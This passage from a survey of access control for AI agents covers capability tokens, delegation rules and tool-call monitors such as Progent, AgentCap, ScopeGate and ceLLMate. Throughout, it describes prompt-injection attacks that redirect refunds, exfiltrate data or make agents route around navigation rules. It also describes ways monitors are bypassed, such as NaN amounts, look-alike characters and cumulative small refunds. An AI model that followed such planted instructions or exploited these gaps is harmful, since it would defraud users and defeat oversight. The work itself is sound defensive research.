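Token B causes trouble in practice. In *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) complained that MCP forbade servers to forward tokens but did not standardise how they should obtain their own, so even official servers could not follow the advice. Many developers instead use a fixed key that never expires. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

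### Tokens that the holder can weaken

A bearer token works for anyone who has it. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove it also holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But a legitimate holder may also want to pass on only part of its access.

Suppose the office's AI service may read all the stored files, and it wants a helper agent to summarise one report. The service's token is probably a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format in which the issuer signs a list of rights, so any change to the list invalidates the signature. The service can give the helper the whole token, or it can send the token to the issuer and request a narrower one, which is called token exchange. MCP's list of supporting standards does not include token exchange.

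Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder itself add the restriction. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses them for groups of AI agents. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short signature. Nobody can compute the signature without the key or work out the key from the signature.

The storage company has a root key K that it never gives out. To let the service read all files, it computes two signatures:

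```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "id = 481")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
```

Each signature becomes the key for the next one. The service receives the two lines of text and s1, but neither K nor s0. At 14:00 it adds two restrictions for the helper:

```
s2 = HMAC(s1, "file = /reports/2026-Q1.pdf")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10")
```

The helper receives all four lines of text and s3. When the helper requests the report, the storage company recomputes the whole chain from K and the text and compares its result with s3. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction. The service has narrowed "read all files" to "read one report for ten minutes" without having to contact the storage company.

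Suppose an attacker hijacks the helper and deletes the time limit. The text now ends with the file restriction, for which the correct signature is s2. The helper has only s3 and cannot compute s2 from it. Changing 14:10 to 18:00 also fails, because the new signature would be HMAC(s2, "time < 18:00"), which requires s2. The helper can add a valid fifth line by computing HMAC(s3, "time < 18:00"), but the storage company enforces both time limits, so the earlier one still applies.

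The service still has its own broader token, so the restriction protects the files only if the helper cannot read the service's memory and the service adds the restriction before the token reaches the helper.

Veski and colleagues found that adding a restriction to a macaroon with up to ten restrictions took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with about 0.3 milliseconds for a token exchange. The difference hardly matters today, because a complete request in their trial system took 10.8 seconds on average, including about ten seconds for calls to the language model. They argue that repeatedly contacting the issuer will become a bottleneck as models get faster and agents more numerous. However, every outside service in their own system still has to contact a central server before it acts, because only that server can check the tokens.

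That dependence arises because checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can also make new macaroons. Prakash therefore describes every verifier as a potential forger. That risk is tolerable within one company but not across many.

Biscuit tokens avoid the problem by using public-key signatures, which one party makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The holder can still add restrictions, written in a small logic language called Datalog. Veski and colleagues considered Biscuits too slow and too large for frequent messages between agents. Prakash, whose work builds on Biscuits, found that each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes and that checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond.

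| Token | Who can narrow it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed JWT | Nobody | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| JWT with token exchange | The issuer, on request | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Anyone with the root key |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the public key |

### Delegation between agents

OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that access passes in one step from a client to a server. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that neither assumption holds for agents. Developers who use OAuth unmodified end up either letting the agent replay the user's own token or giving it a broad fixed key, and in both cases nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The paper also reports that the lack of a standard format for recording a chain of delegations is holding back adoption by companies.

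*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. The user signs the delegation token, which states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that receives this token can confirm that it refers to a real user and a properly registered agent. The service can then identify who authorized the agent, which would be hidden if the agent replayed the user's token.

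*AgentCap* (2026) gives exact rules for passing rights down a chain. Let a token have an action *a*, a resource *r*, a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and a number *d* of further delegations. An agent can derive a new token from it only if:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

Under the last condition, *d* falls at each step, so every chain must end. But the action and resource must stay the same, so an agent with access to a folder cannot use these rules to pass on access to just one file, as the macaroon's holder could. The inequalities also apply only between one new token and its parent. An agent with ten calls could satisfy them while giving ten calls to each of two helpers, so the gateway that checks the calls has to enforce any shared total.

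*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker of about 160 lines of Python that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. The broker blocked four attacks that had succeeded on an ordinary agent system: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra rights and a compromised helper. Prakash's software rejected all 600 attempts in a test with six kinds of attack, including delegating too many times and evading the audit record. In both cases the researchers tested their own systems on attacks they had chosen. The results suggest that a short program can enforce a token's limits.

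### Boberg's task-scoped capabilities

In *Security Like It's 1977*, published by the code-security company Semgrep in January 2026, Boberg argues that OAuth checks the wrong thing. It establishes whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation, triggered by a particular prompt, should have access to a particular file. An agent connected to mail, database and shell servers can use all their tools at any time, whatever its task.

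Boberg proposed an addition to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for passing tasks between agents. Each server advertises the kinds of access it can give. Before starting a task, an agent requests the access it needs and states a purpose and restrictions. For the sales report, it might request permission to list and read files in the first-quarter folder for five minutes, "to summarise quarterly reports". The server issues a capability covering only access that the agent requested, the server offers and policy allows. Every later tool call must cite a capability, and the server rejects any call that the capability doesn't cover. If the report contains an instruction to delete all files and the agent tries to follow it, the call fails because the agent has no capability for deleting. The agent can also obtain a narrower capability to give to a helper. Boberg leaves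 the token format open and suggests Biscuits and macaroons, among others.

However, the agent writes its own request, so if it has already read hostile text, it could request the right to delete files and give a plausible purpose. The protection then depends on the policy, or on a person who reads the request.

The tool call in Boberg's example also gives the file's path and the capability's number separately. The number resembles the keys that Miller and colleagues distinguished from true capabilities, because the agent has to choose which number to use with which path. An agent that holds capabilities for two folders could still follow a stranger's instruction to take a file from the wrong one.

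Boberg's plan for introducing the system is also weak in its second phase, when servers accept capabilities but use the agent's ordinary rights if a call doesn't cite one. A hijacked agent could leave the capability out. The protection takes effect only in the third phase, when servers reject such calls, and even then the plan keeps broad "legacy" grants as a fallback.

kurt-r2c posted the proposal to the A2A project on GitHub as *Capability Negotiation for A2A*. It is labelled a draft and has one comment. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A requires every operation, such as viewing or cancelling a task, to be checked against what the caller is authorized to access. This protects each caller's tasks from other callers, whereas Boberg wanted each task to come with its own rights.

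MCP kept OAuth scopes in its July revision but deprecated sampling. Boberg had criticised sampling because it lets a remote server send prompts to the user's model, which might then call tools on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers not to add sampling to new software, but existing uses will keep working for at least a year.

### NIST's project on agent identity

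NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a laboratory demonstration of how existing standards could apply to agents. The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a system that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The project would cover agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially.

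Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invites further comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre plans to end the project with a practical guide for companies.

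*Back to the Future* expresses more confidence in existing standards than Boberg does. It accepts that agents bring new security problems, but argues that many of the identity problems in early deployments are decades old and that developers can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens restricted to one recipient. Developers can indeed issue such tokens, and the macaroon example needs nothing newer than 2014. But someone still had to decide that the helper needed that report and that ten minutes was enough, because token standards don't specify what access a task requires.

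### What a valid token leaves open

Many services still offer only coarse scopes. A "files:read" scope may cover both the sales report and the payroll file, and a client cannot request less than the smallest scope on offer. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a client describe the access it wants in detail. However, the service has to support that level of detail, and someone or something has to write the description.

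Even a narrow token is dangerous if the agent can read it. An agent with a shell can print any keys in its environment variables. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that security researchers found that a specially written package name could expose cloud credentials inside an Amazon sandbox for agents, a flaw Amazon has since fixed. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that keep credentials with a custodian, a separate program that checks each request against the agent's grant and carries out the operation itself. A hijacked agent then has no credentials to steal, though it can still request any operation the grant allows.

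Revocation can be slow when a server checks a signed token without contacting the issuer, because the server cannot detect that the issuer has cancelled it. If the token lasts an hour, a thief may be able to use it for most of an hour after the manager cancels it. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check applies here, since a token is a remembered result. *CAPMAS* avoids the delay because its central server checks every use, and cancelling one request number invalidates all the tokens derived from it, but nothing works when the central server is down. One system in the survey lets an agent that serves several people keep its access after a cancellation as long as at least one other person's authorization still covers it, so an auditor who sees a cancellation cannot assume that the access has ended.

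A valid token also doesn't show that an action serves the user's task. Veski and colleagues discuss a user who asks for the average salary of a project's developers. The personnel system can't calculate averages, so the agent gets permission to read individual salary records. If the model strays from the task and requests the chief executive's salary, the token is still genuine, unexpired and broad enough to cover the request.

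*CAPMAS* narrows the choice of rights beforehand by comparing the user's question with a description of each available right. In tests with more than 3,100 rights, it included every right the task needed for about 91% of requests and removed 99.5% of the unnecessary ones, which would still leave about 15. It also writes the user's question into the macaroon as a signed line, so no agent can permanently alter it. Before the personnel system releases a record, the central server has a language model compare the request with the question. Veski and colleagues call this check a heuristic. The signatures can guarantee that the question arrives intact, but the decision about whether the chief executive's salary is relevant to it still depends on the model.

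## A payment agent: checking every tool call outside the model

A token that permits refunds has the same weakness as one that permits reading salaries: it stays valid when the model strays from the task. Suppose a shop runs a refund agent, an AI service that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and returns money through a payment company. An employee asks it to deal with the morning's requests. One comes from Lena, who paid $42 for a lamp that arrived broken, and the agent should propose this call:

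```
issue_refund(order = 7731, amount = 42, account = "lena")
```

An attacker has also written in, claiming to be Lena and giving a new account for her refund. If the model treats the message as genuine, it makes the same call, using the same tool and token, but with the attacker's account. The shop cannot remove the tool without ending refunds, so software outside the model has to check the account and the amount on every call.

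### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often use a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents, to carry tool calls from a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June audit of specific versions of the public source code for two general frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and for the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check that runs after the model proposes a call and refuses it unless a fixed policy permits the call's actual values. Neither the frameworks nor the toolkit had such a check by default.

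LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name in the model's call, usually check that the inputs have the right form, and run the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same, and if the name matches no tool, it returns an error to the model rather than treating the mistake as a security event. A check on form would reject the word "lots" as an amount, but it would accept the attacker's account number, which is as well formed as Lena's.

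Stripe's toolkit has two coarse limits. The developer lists the actions an agent may take, and a restricted key determines which operations Stripe will accept from the agent. Within those limits, the toolkit passes to Stripe whatever amount, customer and payment the model has chosen.

These controls determine which tools the agent may use, but not whether it may pay a particular person a particular amount. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", though a list of tools is not a capability in the older sense of an unforgeable token. The shop's key authorizes a refund, but the account that receives it may come from a stranger's email. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because one party supplied the permission and another supplied the file name.

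Developers can add their own check, and both general frameworks let them require human approval. Mellafe Zuvic therefore treats the gap as a design choice that leaves checking to developers, and does not report it as a vulnerability in any product. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may do more checks.

The gap matters partly because models can often be led to propose bad payments. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion tests of 27 models, the attacker presented a forbidden action as something the user's task required. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and 15 flagship models 19% of the time. This presentation greatly affected some models. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of cases when the attacker asked crudely and in every case when it seemed part of the task. A shop that handles thousands of simple emails has a reason to choose a cheap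 model, though the tests do not show which models companies use.

### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a reference monitor between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. When the refund agent proposes a call, ScopeGate applies these checks in order:

1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails.
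2. **Authorization:** any restricted value, such as the account, must be on its approved list.
3. **Money ceiling:** the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit for that tool.
4. **Idempotency:** the call must come with a trusted key, a unique number that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and pay it only once.
5. **Default deny:** the call goes ahead only if it has passed everything else, and any error counts as a refusal.

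An early prototype compared the amount with the ceiling in a way that let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than $50 does not refuse NaN. ScopeGate now applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. It allows an amount only after confirming that it lies within the range, and NaN fails that test.

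No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, and the policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation. The shop's own software could load the accounts of the morning's customers from its order records before the agent reads any email. The attacker's message might then change the account in the proposed call, but not the approved list. But ScopeGate checks each value separately. If a $50 refund due to another customer sets the ceiling at $50, the agent could send Lena $50 for a $42 lamp. Preventing that requires a rule that ties the amount to the order.

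Mellafe Zuvic first gave LangChain a fixed call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. The call went through to a simulated payment system with the default set-up, but not with ScopeGate in place. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past its checks with tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and odd number formats. Mellafe Zuvic then used GLM-5.2 as an attacker, giving it the reason for each refusal so that it could try again. Over 40 rounds, it made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed, as well as nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

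These samples are small, and the system's designer chose the tests. A monitor that wrongly refused one legitimate call in twenty would have about a 60% chance of allowing all ten, if they were a random sample of a shop's work. The attack tests are better evidence, because a short program that compares an account with a list has few ways to go wrong, but they cover only what the list can express. Mellafe Zuvic describes the result as containment, not a cure for prompt injection.

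### Progent's rules

A shop will often need conditions that involve several values at once. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer a small language for writing them. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's inputs, a fallback and a priority. For Lena's refund, the shop could use this rule:

```
allow issue_refund
when { order == 7731 and account == "lena"
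       and 0 < amount and amount ≤ 42 }
fallback request user inspection
priority 1
```

Before the tool runs, Progent checks the values in the model's call against the conditions. A refund of $42 to Lena meets all of them and goes ahead. A refund to the attacker's account fails one, and since no other rule allows it, Progent blocks it. Conditions can also test whether a value is in a list or matches a text pattern, such as any email address at one company.

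The fallback determines what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model explaining why the call failed, so that it can try something else. In the shop, Progent would ask the employee. Progent assumes that the user is honest, so a shop that let customers talk to the agent directly could not treat them as the trusted user.

Progent checks higher-priority rules first, and if two rules have the same priority, it applies the one that forbids the call. The shop could therefore add a high-priority rule against refunds above $500, and no later rule written for a particular order could override it.

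The rule for Lena contains facts the agent learns only after opening her order, so Progent lets the rules change during a task. A developer can specify that whenever a trusted order lookup returns an account, Progent adds that account to the ones allowed for refunds. Alternatively, a language model can write rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent works. The model first sees the latest tool call, without its result, and decides whether the rules may need changing. If they do, it reads the result and rewrites them.

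In Shi and colleagues' tests, checking calls against the rules took an average of about two milliseconds per task. Having a model write and revise the rules raised the average time per task from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds.

### AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues ran those tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues also used for PFI. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes 97 ordinary tasks, a set of attacker goals, and places in the simulated accounts, such as an email or a transaction, where the attacker's text can be inserted. The attack cases pair every task with every goal from the same area of work. Banking has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 of the original 629 cases.

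Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards, because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

In one banking case, the user asks how much a New Year's gift for a friend cost. The agent fetches recent transactions, and the subject line of one contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to make a payment that includes the name of the user's music streaming service. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered the question correctly and also followed the attacker's instruction. A score for task completion alone would not have detected the attack. A limit on the payment amount would not have stopped it, because the attacker wanted the information in the payment,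 but a list of approved accounts would have.

The benchmark has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case where the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker's text replaces the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, so a low completion rate under attack is not always caused by the defence.

### How well Progent worked

The results depend on who wrote the rules. In these tests, GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote any rules that people did not:

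| Test | Author of the rules | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | People allowed common read-only tools, GPT-4o wrote the rest | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 7.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | People | 70.3% | 0% |

In Agent Security Bench, the attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's list. The hand-written rules allow only trusted tools, so the attack cannot succeed. Hand-written rules also stopped every attack on a medical-records agent by forbidding the agent to delete databases. In both cases, the attack required a tool that no ordinary task needed. The refund agent is harder to protect because the attacker wants it to use a tool that it needs for its ordinary work.

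Letting the rules change during a task raised the share of messaging tasks GPT-4o completed from 61.9% to 90.5%, because some necessary tool calls only became apparent along the way. It also cut the attack success rate in banking from 9.7% to 2.8%, because the original rules were often too broad and GPT-4o could narrow them once it knew the right recipient.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent largely preserved task completion, but *AgentCap* reports a larger loss. In its test of Progent's published software, with GPT-4o writing the rules, the agent completed 68% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with about 81% without a defence. During attacks, completion fell from 74% to 60%. The rules often permitted only the values that GPT-4o had predicted from the user's request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. *AgentCap* promotes a competing system, but it tests both systems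 on the same tasks.

A small outside test supports Progent's security results. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the ordinary attacks. They tried only one such attack, and a weak model may fail at the attacker's task for reasons unrelated to the defence.

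Narisetty and colleagues worry more about the benchmarks themselves. Twelve earlier defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost every attack in fixed tests, later failed against attackers who adapted to them. Against most of the twelve, these attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on a model or a detector to recognise hostile text, whereas Progent compares values with rules, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Narisetty and colleagues think this may make Progent harder to defeat, but say their test does not establish it.

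### AgentCap: tokens tied to a session

Progent checks tool calls but does not issue tokens for them. AgentCap, from November 2026, does both. It treats every proposed call as an untrusted request. If its policy allows the request, it issues a signed token that usually lasts only long enough for that call, and a separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the sample policy for sending money, each token expires after 30 seconds and can be used only once.

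Each token specifies the agent and the session that may use it. Suppose the shop's agent handles Lena's refund in one session while another session handles a complaint. If hostile text in the complaint takes over the second session, that session cannot use a token from Lena's session, even if it obtains a copy.

A supervising agent may pass Lena's refund to a helper under *AgentCap*'s rules for narrowing delegated tokens. The supervisor signs the helper's token. When the helper uses it, the gateway traces the chain of tokens back to the original, checks every signature, and refuses the call if any token in the chain has been revoked. Other agents can message the helper without gaining its rights, but a hostile message could still cause the helper to misuse them.

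AgentCap also tracks where certain values came from, much as the origin-tracking systems do. The shop could mark the account number as a protected value, its order records as trusted and customers' emails as untrusted. AgentCap would then refuse an account number that appeared only in an email, but accept one that also appeared in the order record. The policy can require the agent to look up the order first. The agent must also state a purpose from an approved list, but the stated purpose is weak evidence of good intentions because the model chooses it.

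The researchers wrote a policy for each part of AgentDojo and finalized it before running a newer version of the benchmark with 949 attack cases. They also used InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
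| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

In smaller tests, AgentCap also rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session. The researchers ran each benchmark condition only once, and they wrote the policies knowing the ordinary tasks, whereas a shop could not know every request in advance. The zeros with GPT-5.4 are still impressive, but GPT-4o's results under the same policies show that the policies still permitted some harmful calls, which GPT-5.4 may not have proposed.

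AgentCap's trust scores could cause trouble for a payment agent. Each agent's score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after a refused call, and recovers slowly after normal ones. In the sample policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. A single refused call would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal results before it could make payments again. An attacker could use one planted instruction to halt the shop's refunds, even without stealing anything. The shop could choose gentler settings, but it would then take longer to restrict an agent that really had gone wrong.

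### Forty refunds of $50

A check on each call can also miss harm that builds up over many calls. Suppose an attacker opens forty customer accounts, buys a $50 item with each, and emails to ask for forty refunds without returning anything. The emails are convincing, so the agent agrees to every refund. Each one is for a real order, goes to the account that paid, and stays within a $50 ceiling, so every call passes the check and the shop loses $2,000.

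To prevent this, the monitor has to track what the agent has already paid. Let *S* be the total so far, *a* the amount of the proposed refund and *L* the overall limit. The monitor allows the refund only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*, and then adds *a* to *S*. With a limit of $500, the first ten refunds pass. The eleventh would bring the total to $550, so the monitor refuses it, which limits the loss to $500.

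The monitor must check the total against the limit and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two $50 refunds might arrive together when the total is $450. Each would appear to bring the total to $500, so both would pass and the total would reach $550. The monitor also has to return the amount to the allowance if a payment fails.

The shop must then decide what to count. If the total resets each session, an attacker can spread the forty requests over forty sessions and never come near the limit. A limit per customer fails too, because the attacker has forty accounts. A daily limit for the whole shop would work, but a product recall could exhaust it by mid-morning, and honest customers would have to wait for an employee to raise it.

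As published, ScopeGate, Progent and AgentCap do not keep a running total of this kind. ScopeGate's idempotency key prevents the same refund from going out twice, but these are forty different refunds. Progent's conditions refer only to the current call, although a developer could write an update that reduces the remaining allowance after each payment. AgentCap's "budget" counts uses of a token, not dollars, and AgentCap issues tokens without checking how many it has issued before, so the agent can request a new one for each refund. Unless the shop's software flagged the refunds as unusual, forty successful ones would even raise the agent's trust score from 0.8 to about 0.87.

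This table shows which control would stop each of four bad calls, assuming a sound policy and a $500 total:

| Proposed call | First control to stop it |
|---|---|
| Delete a customer's record | List of tools |
| Refund "lots" to Lena | Check on the form of the inputs |
| Refund $42 to the attacker's account | Check on the values |
| Make an eleventh $50 refund | Running total |

### Mistakes in the policy

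A monitor enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing complete and correct rules. Shi and colleagues provide two checkers for these rules. One finds conditions that do not make sense for a value's type, such as treating a number as a list. The other uses a logic solver to find rules for the same tool whose conditions overlap, and warns the author to check that the overlap is intentional. Neither checker can detect a mistyped amount, such as $500 where the shop meant $50.

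AgentCap's analyser checks a whole policy before anyone uses it. It looks for dangerous combinations, such as access to private data along with a way to send it out, and for legitimate tasks that the rules make impossible. In a customer-service policy, it found that two conflicting rules prevented the agent from ever obtaining the right to delete a customer. The researchers had made a similar mistake in their banking policy and corrected it.

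Omissions are harder to find. The researchers found that some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used values the policy did not protect. Others brought in a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. If specialists leave such gaps in a policy for a benchmark they know well, a shop should expect gaps in its own. The researchers suggest extending the analyser to flag these omissions.

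### Updates that read hostile text

Villa and colleagues also object to letting a model revise Progent's rules, because the model may read hostile text in a tool's result and loosen the rules in response. For the refund agent, that text could be a customer's email saying that the policy needs updating to allow a new account.

Shi and colleagues had anticipated this, so they made the model decide whether an update is needed before it sees the result. They also instructed it to grant only what the user's task requires. They then wrote attacks that addressed the updating model directly, telling it to permit the tools the attacker needed. The most successful of these worked 4.0% of the time overall, compared with 2.2% for ordinary attacks. In banking, however, one attack raised the rate from 2.8% to 12.5%. With several weaker models, ordinary attacks also succeeded substantially more often when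 the model updated the rules than when the rules stayed fixed.

Villa and colleagues recommend giving the decision to a separate model, isolated from the agent. A later version of Progent can instead ask the user to approve changes. Shi and colleagues tested this arrangement assuming a careful user who would never allow payments to just anyone and would refuse to add a malicious account. They also simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, and report that attacks designed for this situation raised the attacks' success rate only slightly. The careless-user test is more informative for a busy shop, because people in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous request.

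For refunds, the shop can avoid the problem by having ordinary software copy accounts and prices from its order records into the rules. ScopeGate requires this kind of separation. The separation works because the shop already has the facts in a database, but it would not help an agent whose next legitimate step depends on a document it has just read.

### What the checks leave out

Even with accurate rules, Progent cannot check whether Lena's lamp was broken. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the rights a task needs, such as persuading an agent to prefer one legitimate product over another. Their later tests leave out two AgentDojo attacks of this type, in which planted text steers the agent towards a particular hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information could mislead a person in the same way. That is a fair reason not to count the failure against Progent,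 but a shop would still lose the money.

The checks also don't cover free-text answers. Villa and colleagues criticise Progent for covering only tool calls, and Shi and colleagues agree that attacks on a model's text are outside its scope. AgentCap missed some attacks of this kind, and ScopeGate does not examine ordinary text either. A shop could check who receives the agent's emails, but a reply to the right customer might still contain a false promise or a fraudulent phone number. The agent's report to the employee at the end of the morning could also say that Lena's refund failed because her account has changed, and give the attacker's account number. The employee may then manually send the payment that the monitor blocked.

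## A browser agent: deriving access from the task

A browser agent is an AI service that uses websites by clicking and typing as a person would. Its user might ask for almost anything a website offers, and the request is often the only trusted description of the task. A shop can fill in the rules for a refund agent from its own order records, but a browser agent has no such database, so a person or program has to translate the user's request into a set of permissions.

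### Two requests about issue 745

Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a programmer who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, each on a numbered page called an issue. The programmer is logged in, so an unrestricted agent could also delete projects or give a stranger access to the code. The smallest grant lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and gives it nothing else on GitLab or in the rest of the browser session. The programmer then asks the agent to "summarize issue 745 for me", which needs less:

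| Request | Open and read issue 745 | Comment on issue 745 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment that the work is done | yes | yes | no |
| Summarise the issue | yes | no | no |

The agent should therefore lose the right to comment when the first request ends. If it keeps that right, a stranger's text in the issue could lead it to post in the programmer's name when its only job is to read.

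The second grant is harder to work out because the agent has now opened the issue, so its context contains strangers' comments. An attacker might have commented that a proper summary also requires the project's access keys. If a model that has read this comment writes the new grant, the attacker can influence the grant. A separate model could avoid this, without wiping the agent's context, by writing the grant from the programmer's words alone, but those words may not be enough. The request mentions only issue 745, and if that issue depends on another, a good summary might need both.

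A browser agent in effect runs a new program for each request, whereas a phone app has one fixed purpose. Users also leave a lot unsaid in their requests. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up the old issues has not said which ones are old, or whether tidying includes deleting.

### Rules for web requests instead of clicks

Even someone who knew which permissions to grant would have to express them in terms a monitor can check. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect of a click at a given position depends on the website, the page's state and the screen resolution, so a rule about where an agent may click doesn't limit what its clicks can do.

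Rules about navigation are also easy to get around. In a real attack on OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, text in a public GitHub issue told the agent to find the user's private email address on the discussion site Hacker News and send it to the attacker. An obvious defence is to forbid the agent to navigate to Hacker News. But when Meng and colleagues tried this kind of rule on another agent, that agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

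Their system, ceLLMate, checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites. An agent might reach GitLab's settings by many routes, but adding an SSH key, which lets its owner into the user's code, always ends in the same kind of request to GitLab's server. ceLLMate runs as a Chrome extension and works in five steps:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a file that lists the requests that matter for security and names the action each one performs, such as placing an order.
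2. The developers, or another trusted party, write a library of policies that allow these actions, deny them or attach a condition.
3. When the user states a task, a language model predicts which websites it needs and picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each.
4. The user reviews the choice and confirms it. The policies then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
5. The extension checks every request the agent's browser session sends and blocks those the policies do not permit.

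Suppose the user asks the agent to view an Amazon shopping cart and check out if the total is under $50. The model should pick one policy that permits viewing the cart and another that permits an order up to a maximum amount, and set the maximum to $50. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page. The agent could still place two orders of $49 each, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

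The model that picks the policies receives only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, never a web page. Picking from policies that people have already written is also easier than writing rules from scratch. If the request doesn't name a website, as in "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no access.

The scheme needs website developers to cooperate. Meng and colleagues had to build GitLab's sitemap of 51 operations by hand. They compare the work to writing documentation for programmers, and argue that developers have a reason to protect their users. But if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, ceLLMate leaves users with only the protection they already had, which departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults.

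### How well ceLLMate worked

Meng and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 choose policies for 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. Filling in the values was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time.

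The wrong choices were of three kinds. In one task, the model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart because both the request and the cart policy mentioned a price limit. In others, it granted a right that the task didn't need or omitted one that the task required. For example, when asked to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, a model granted only the right to create.

To test enforcement, the researchers took two GitLab tasks from an existing benchmark, one of which was to comment on an issue. They wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent, rather than relying on prompt injection to fool one. The scripts attempted attacks such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. It increased the time for a series of page loads from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds, depending on the size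 of the sitemap.

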